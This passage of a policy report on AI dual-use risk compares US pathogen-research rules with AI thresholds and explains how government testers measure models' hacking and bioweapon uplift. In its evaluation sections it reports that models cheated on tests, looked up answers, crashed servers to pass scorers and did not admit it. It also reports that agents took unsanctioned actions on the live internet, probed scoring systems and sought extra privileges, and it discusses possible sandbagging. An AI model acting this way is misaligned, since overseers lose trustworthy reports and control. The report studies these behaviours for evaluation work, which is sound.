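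The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was meant to close the gaps in the earlier rules. It greatly lengthened the list of agents and increased the number of effects covered to nine. It left out HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, probably because so many medical researchers work on them. For the gravest risks, it replaced the list with a second category, which covered any pathogen that an experiment was likely to make capable of starting a pandemic, regardless of what the pathogen was like beforehand.

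The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, the month in which President Trump ordered a replacement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, has no list of agents. It keeps seven effects, nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, and applies them to research on any biological agent if that research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition, whereas under the 2012 policy they could often fund it with precautions. An independent body must first review any project that might meet the definition.

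The US policy on high-risk life-sciences research still seems to depend on subjective judgement, although ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) praises it for replacing several subjective policies with one clear standard. A scientist can check whether a virus is on a list, but competent scientists may disagree about whether an experiment could have significant consequences for society. An institution that misjudges an experiment can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, which gives it a reason to avoid borderline work. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' fears that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

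The new policy does not restrict most computer work. Officials will instead set up a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. Scientists may use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once they propose to make a dangerous one in the laboratory.

### What carries over to AI models

Published thresholds for AI models also go out of date, but in the opposite direction. As computers got faster, the 40-bit limit became stricter in practice, because the products it allowed protected less and less. A limit on training compute becomes looser, because developers can build more capable models without crossing it. De Mooy wants a public equivalent of the key-length rule for AI, and wants officials to have the authority to update the criteria as the technology changes. The experience with encryption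 supports both proposals, because companies could easily follow a published number but officials were slow to change it.

Limits on American encryption did little good once buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, and limits on one country's AI models have the same weakness if developers in another country publish equally capable ones.

The hacking-tool rules are a more useful precedent for protecting defenders, because the 2017 exemptions name activities, such as reporting a vulnerability, that remain legitimate however powerful the tools become. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can also apply a consent test more easily than a toolmaker, because it can ask customers to prove that they own a system and it keeps control of the model afterwards. Toolmakers usually cannot see how their products are used after the sale, and the same is true of developers that publish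 their models' weights.

The 2012 pathogen policy combined two lists, an approach that is harder to copy for hacking. Anthrax is easy to tell from a harmless laboratory bacterium, and most biologists never handle it. The nearest equivalent for hacking would combine a list of skills with a list of targets, as China's draft export rules do for malicious code, but hacking targets are much harder to tell apart than pathogens.

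Reviewers of pathogen research also know what they are reviewing, because a biologist has to describe an experiment before doing it, just as an engineer chooses a key length before selling an encryption product. An AI developer cannot similarly describe a model's hacking ability in advance. American officials could also enforce the pathogen policies by withholding research grants, but that would have little effect on an AI company that relies on private investors.

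The greatest difference between AI models and these earlier technologies is how much a single product can do. An encryption program has one main function, and an engineer could shorten its key from 128 bits to 40 without affecting the rest of the software. A large language model may use the same weights to write exploits, translate contracts and help a nurse draft a letter, and nobody can reduce one of those abilities by an exact amount and be sure that the others will stay the same. If officials restrict the export of the whole model, as they did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, people who use it for harmless work lose access along with hackers.

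## How do government testers measure cyber-offence?

AISI and CAISI measure a model's hacking ability by giving the model something to attack, because nobody can work out that ability from the model's design. Their tests range from puzzles that an expert could finish in minutes to simulated company networks that would take an expert days. The testers follow much the same procedure each time, and nearly every choice they make can change the score.

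### From access to score

Testers need a copy of the model or a connection to it, preferably before its public release. AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. But an early version can differ from a later one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute received two versions of Mythos Preview and that the second was better at hacking. A government that clears an early version may not have tested what customers will use. The testers published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and CAISI notes that the hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests.

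The testers then switch off safeguards such as classifiers. A model may still refuse some tasks because its developer trained it to, and a refusal would look like a failure in the results.

Next, testers connect the model to a computer with ordinary security software. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. During a long attack, the record of the work outgrows what the model can read at once, so the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI uses a simple scaffold for every model, which makes the comparison fair, but a determined attacker could build a better scaffold.

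Testers also have to decide whether to allow internet access. A real attacker would have it, but a model can use it to look up the answers or reach systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in July, when the institute was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, records 19 instances in 122 attempts of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents did not succeed, and AISI knows of no harm. Later in the year, it ran its hardest test with the internet off.

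The budget limits how much work the model may do. AISI counts tokens, and generally allows up to 2.5 million for an easy task, 50 million for a hard one and 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of exploit-writing that both governments use, instead allows 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley argue that a limit on money would penalise expensive models, and a limit on time would penalise models whose providers were slow that day.

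Testers repeat each task because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI usually makes five attempts at a narrow task and ten at a simulated network, and reports the average. Lee and Brumley make three attempts and count the best result. A model that solved every task on exactly one attempt in three would score 33% if its attempts were averaged and 100% if only the best one counted. The average is a better guide to how reliable a model is, while the best result is a better guide to what it can do at all.

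A program usually scores the test, for example by checking whether the model has retrieved a hidden piece of text. The testers then compare the score with those of other models. CAISI combines results from several tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on this scale using only ExploitBench, so its position is less certain than those of the other models.

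### Narrow tasks

AISI's narrow tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a small, isolated system and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Each exercise tests a particular skill, such as finding flaws in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

AISI sorts the exercises into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

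AISI gave a different expert-level score for Mythos Preview when it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%. The switch to a newer version of the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because the newer version was better at hacking. AISI may have changed the set of tasks, since its publications describe sets of 71, 78 and 95. The drop is also small enough to be chance. All four scores in the GPT-5.5 comparison match a whole number of successes out of 105, which would be five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI did run 105 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 of them, and five more successes would have brought its score to 73%.

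With 105 independent attempts, a model whose true success rate was 70% would score between about 61% and 79% in 95% of tests. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would amount to three successes, so an official should treat the two models as equal on this test. The gap of about 20 points between them and the other two models is much harder to explain by chance.

Capture-the-flag exercises are cheap and easy to score, and a large set of them covers many skills. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their weaknesses as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. A model that does well on them may therefore still be unable to break into a real, defended network.

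### Writing exploits

ExploitBench tests what a model can do with a known vulnerability, but not whether it could have found the vulnerability itself. Lee and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University, chose 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. They gave each model a description of the flaw and Google's fix, then asked it to write an exploit for the unfixed version. Criminals do something similar when they study a security update and attack people who have not installed it.

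Earlier tests often counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley object that crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it, and they divide the process of taking control into 16 steps in five groups. A model has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside the browser engine, extend that control past the engine's protective sandbox, and run code of its choice. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which selected models reached each stage in spring 2026.

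| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have scored Mythos Preview at 90% and GPT-5.5 at 66%, which looks like a moderate lead. At the last stage, Mythos Preview leads 18 to 0. Where a test stops therefore matters a great deal to an official judging whether a new model poses a different kind of risk.

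The researchers also tested how much the results depended on their setup. When they added reminders during the task, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard scaffold, it ran its own code on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost. These differences are large in the middle of the ladder, but none comes close to closing the gap with Mythos Preview at the top.

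AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with ExploitBench in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24.4%. On average, the leading American models used 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

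Kimi K3 scored 32% without finishing a single browser exploit, so the percentages must include credit for partial progress. The model could do some of the work, which might still save time for a human expert who knew how to finish.

### Attacking a simulated network

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to one part and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

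Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. The newer version finished in six of ten attempts. By July, CAISI reported an average of 28.5 steps for the strongest American models, 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Ten attempts is a small number. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well, and a standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

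(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. Three successes in ten give 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the other models gives the intervals below.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
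| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Best model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but that doesn't prove the versions are equally good. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. This result is therefore too weak to show with confidence that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. AISI had other reasons to think it was better, including results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control system of an industrial plant. The first version never completed Cooling Tower, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

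The intervals also don't account for a more serious uncertainty, whether the results would hold on other networks. They cover only chance variation between attempts, and all ten attempts took place on the same network. A model that happened to be good at one awkward step in The Last Ones would do well every time but might fail on a different company's network. Testers would need more ranges, not more attempts, to detect this.

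Both ranges contain a deliberate route for the attacker, and nobody defends them. In the autumn AISI tried a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. It planted no route to the goal and added protections that a careful company would have, such as a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design.

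AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short its other attempt, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework.

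Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a confidence interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate, so luck can't explain the result. The agents formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and they built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. Testers can still compare the two models by cost and time, although their success rates no longer distinguish them.

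AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though the models still had no passwords. The test therefore measured what a model can do from a foothold inside a well-protected network, but not whether it can get that foothold. More attempts could not have fixed this flaw. AISI also had to turn off a Windows protection for login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards.

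Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. That seems right, since many real networks are less carefully secured than Zero Energy, though they are also larger and messier. Haigh also said that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

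### The cyber time horizon

Officials also want to know how fast models' hacking ability is improving. A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks is a poor guide, because it stops rising once a model can do them all. AISI therefore estimates a cyber time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that a model completes with a given reliability.

To find a model's 80% time horizon, AISI rates each narrow task by how long it takes an expert and records how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length. It then fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. If a model succeeded at 80% of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be one hour and its 50% horizon four hours. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16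 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

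Independent work has found a similar trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI compares its own figure with a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering, which AISI derived from the results of METR, a non-profit evaluator.

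The trend depends heavily on the token budget. AISI chose 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, but the newer models make better use of a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models from the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the trend of doubling every 4.7 months steepened by that much, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year.

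These estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on the small budget, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Testers calculate a horizon from the decline in a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and a model that hardly ever fails shows no such decline. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI published these results, so the later figure of 14 hours is probably an extrapolation beyond any task AISI had set.

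An official can reasonably conclude that models' hacking ability has been doubling in months rather than years. The evidence is too limited to show whether it doubles every three months or every six, or when a model will pass a particular threshold.

### When a high score overstates ability

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had by then rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months because the original could no longer distinguish between strong models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger collection of exploit-writing tasks.

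One explanation for the drop is that GPT-6 Astra's training data covered the older flaws, since people have written publicly about many of them. To prevent simple copying, Lee and Brumley's scoring program changes details of the target on each run, and it gave no credit to 429 submissions that contained fixed memory locations. But a model could still recall the general approach that worked on a particular flaw. The newer flaws may also be harder. Testers could check this by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, memorisation would not be the main reason for the drop.

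Whether memorisation matters to an official depends on the test. If a model remembers the answer to a competition puzzle, its score doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The flaws in ExploitBench, however, come from a browser that billions of people use, and anyone who hasn't updated it is still exposed to them. A model that had memorised how to exploit all 41 flaws would be less skilful than its score suggested, but still dangerous to those people. The lower score is a better guide to how the model would handle new flaws.

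Puzzles from public competitions are especially exposed to this problem. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) confirmed it by adding a web search tool to an existing agent, and proposes using live competitions, whose answers nobody has yet published. When CAISI searched the records of its past tests, it found that some models had looked up solutions online. Others had crashed a server to satisfy the scoring program when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

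CAISI defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers have implemented it. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on an internal test based on known vulnerabilities. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for its o3, and none for the other models.

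Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model the AI Security Institute has checked for cheating has attempted it, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so testers have to read the records of what a model did or have another program search them. At CAISI's rates, cheating would barely change a score of 73%, but 4.8% would be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

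A more convincing test uses real, current software in which nobody has planted a flaw. The security company Irregular ran such a test with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model met 86 of 226 security objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about, including one in a widely used database system. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, so these discoveries are strong evidence of real ability.

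Irregular's difficulty labels are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The testers had predicted how difficult each challenge would be, and the results suggest that what seems hard to people is not always hard for a model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, elite, so that category can still be used to measure future progress.

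The lack of human defenders also makes most high scores hard to interpret. In The Last Ones, models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to what the software detected. AISI's attacks typically took many hours, which might have given a team time to cut off the machines involved. However, many organisations have no such team, or none on duty at the weekend.

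RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in cyber evaluations, and AISI has said it intends to do so. One of Irregular's results suggests that including them could matter a great deal. On its set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra achieved perfect scores for attacking simulated networks and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored only 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that pattern held more widely, the newest models would have become much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden.

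### When a low score understates it

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. The simplest reason for the latter is a token budget that is too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on the narrow tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

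AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If a government restricted models that scored above 20%, this one would cross the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would find it below the threshold, and one who continued to 20 million would find it above.

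Larger token budgets aren't very expensive by government standards. AISI's attempts at narrow tasks with 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and 12 attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The range took five months to build. Officials short of money would do better to cut something other than the length of the attempts.

Lee and Brumley doubt that the 300-turn limit explains the failures they saw. They argue that if it did, most unsuccessful attempts would have used every turn, but models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because some models ended their attempts early. The researchers tried reminders to address this, and GPT-5.5 got noticeably further with them.

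Models also fail because they plan badly. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but cannot put them in order, change course or recover from their own mistakes. AISI saw the same weaknesses in older models, which lost track of their progress and gained little from a larger budget. Kimi K3 may have a milder form of this problem. It completed The Last Ones once, so it was capable of every step, but on average it got only about halfway. It did not finish any exploit on ExploitBench, which looks more like a limit on hacking skill.

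Testers can easily misread a model's failure. AISI designed the Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so it had little chance to attack the equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, and the newer version later completed the range.

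Why a model fails affects how dangerous it is. If it can write exploits but loses its way in a large network, a competent criminal can do the planning and ask it for one piece at a time. If it plans well but cannot write the exploit, the criminal has to find one elsewhere. Testers can distinguish these cases by recording where each attempt stopped, which a single pass rate does not show. AISI does this with the 32 steps, and Lee and Brumley do it with their ladder.

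A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it held back, its score would look like that of a model without the ability. Asking the model would probably not settle the matter, because AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating. Lee and Brumley found 19 serious cases in which agents tried to inspect the scoring system or gain extra privileges on the test machine. These cases show that models sometimes look for signs of how testers will grade them, but not that any model deliberately did worse as a result. More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, and comparing several versions of a model might reveal a suspicious drop in scores.

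For these reasons, AISI describes its results for the Astra models as a minimum. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models help human attackers, which would require a trial with human participants.

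## How does testing for biological and chemical weapons differ?

To test hacking ability, testers can let a model carry out a real break-in on a sealed network and wipe the machines afterwards. They can't test for biological or chemical weapons this way, because a full test would mean making and using the weapon. They measure substitutes instead, such as what the model knows, how good a plan it helps someone write, and whether it helps a beginner with harmless laboratory work.

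A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but in a laboratory it mostly advises a person who does the work by hand. The biological or chemical risk it poses therefore depends partly on how well people can use its advice.

### Questions and written plans

The cheapest substitute is an exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the American non-profit SecureBio. Candidates must work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Each question lists several statements, and the candidate must pick out exactly the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

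SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. The report's score comes from only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the version used, so it isn't comparable with a score on the full set. A related exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

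AISI wrote two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models scored up to 60% higher than these people in biology, which would be about 61%.

AISI also asks models to write laboratory procedures and marks them out of ten. A score below five means the procedure lacks something essential. To check the marks, AISI had some of the procedures tried in a real laboratory, and they proved feasible. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless procedure over several rounds of real experiments. That tests whether a model can learn from results, which a written exam cannot do.

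Exams were most useful when models failed them, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to help a criminal much. Models now outscore experts, so evaluators can no longer tell from a high score whether a model is dangerous or only knowledgeable.

Experts can also question a model freely and judge its answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that one chatbot gave the Stanford microbiologist David Relman steps he had not asked about. The companies replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. More questioning would not settle that dispute, because it does not compare what a person could do with the model to what they could do without it.

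### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and internet access and another group only internet access, then compare the results. Because the second group can already search for public information, the difference between the groups is an estimate of marginal risk.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran such a trial entirely on computers with 57 novices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone, hardly better than guessing, and 28% with large language models (LLMs). The models usually did better on their own than with a novice. On one long virology task, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect the models gave no advantage there because everyone had been given the key scientific paper for the task. If so, much of the models'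 benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right source.

Laboratory trials are rarer. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The researchers chose it because the skills involved might be useful to a malicious actor, but a beginner's mistakes could not produce anything hazardous. Four of the five people with ChatGPT finished within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

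*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the models ran without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet.

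That result surprised many experts, but it does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

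Amazon tested one of its unreleased models by having 527 non-experts write plans and 67 experts grade them (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise plans they had written without it. The graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

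The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift. Yet graders rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in at least 19% of cases for every type of weapon, and in 69% for chemical weapons. Good teaching adds little uplift if people can do as well with a search engine.

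The double requirement makes a false alarm unlikely, but a model would also pass if it greatly helped people begin a plan and didn't help them revise it. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and reports that the model then passed a repeat of the test. The graders could only estimate whether a plan would work, because carrying one out would be unethical.

### Calculating uplift

Researchers can turn the same results into very different uplift figures. The difference subtracts one success rate from the other, and the risk ratio divides one by the other. The odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

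odds ratio = (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it. At Los Alamos, 80% and 60% succeeded. The odds were 4 with the model and 1.5 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7, though people with the model were only 1.3 times as likely to succeed.

| Result | Internet only | With models | Difference, in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
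|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, finished in two attempts | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 23 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Reports often mix up the last two columns. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all their tests, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for producing a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio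 of 4.7 would mean that 54% succeeded with a model, which is 2.7 times as many. A government that set its threshold at "double the success rate" would need to say which ratio it meant.

For the core laboratory tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is best read as modest uplift, but it is also consistent with no uplift.

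### From the exam to the laboratory bench

Models raised novices' scores fivefold on a virology exam but made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the laboratory work. This is partly because experts write exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the novices with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

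Many biologists would add tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reason to think that bad advice was also to blame. They re-examined the chat records and notebooks from the Massachusetts trial for a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the hands-on work was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

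The 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case 41% overstates how well the rest did. More importantly, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about today's models. AISI has said that in its own studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that it hopes to publish more of those results.

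Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They are right that a government shouldn't rely on it, but inexperience does stop most people for a while. Only nine of 153 people in Massachusetts finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

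Laboratory trials are also too slow to use when deciding whether a company may release a particular model. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Massachusetts trial at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. By comparison, twelve attempts at AISI's hardest hacking test cost about $2,000, not counting the cost of building the simulated network. METR suggests running trials twice a year to check whether the cheaper exams are still informative. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which rules out open-weight models. Britain may be able to pay for more of this work through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, though the lab will also use AI to speed up medical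 research.

### When the right answer is secret

Whoever tests a model has to know whether its answers are correct. Much of the knowledge needed to check answers about biology is in published research, but much of nuclear weapons design is classified. An AI company's staff may therefore be unable to judge whether a model has produced a dangerous secret or something plausible but wrong, and officials who do know cannot simply tell them.

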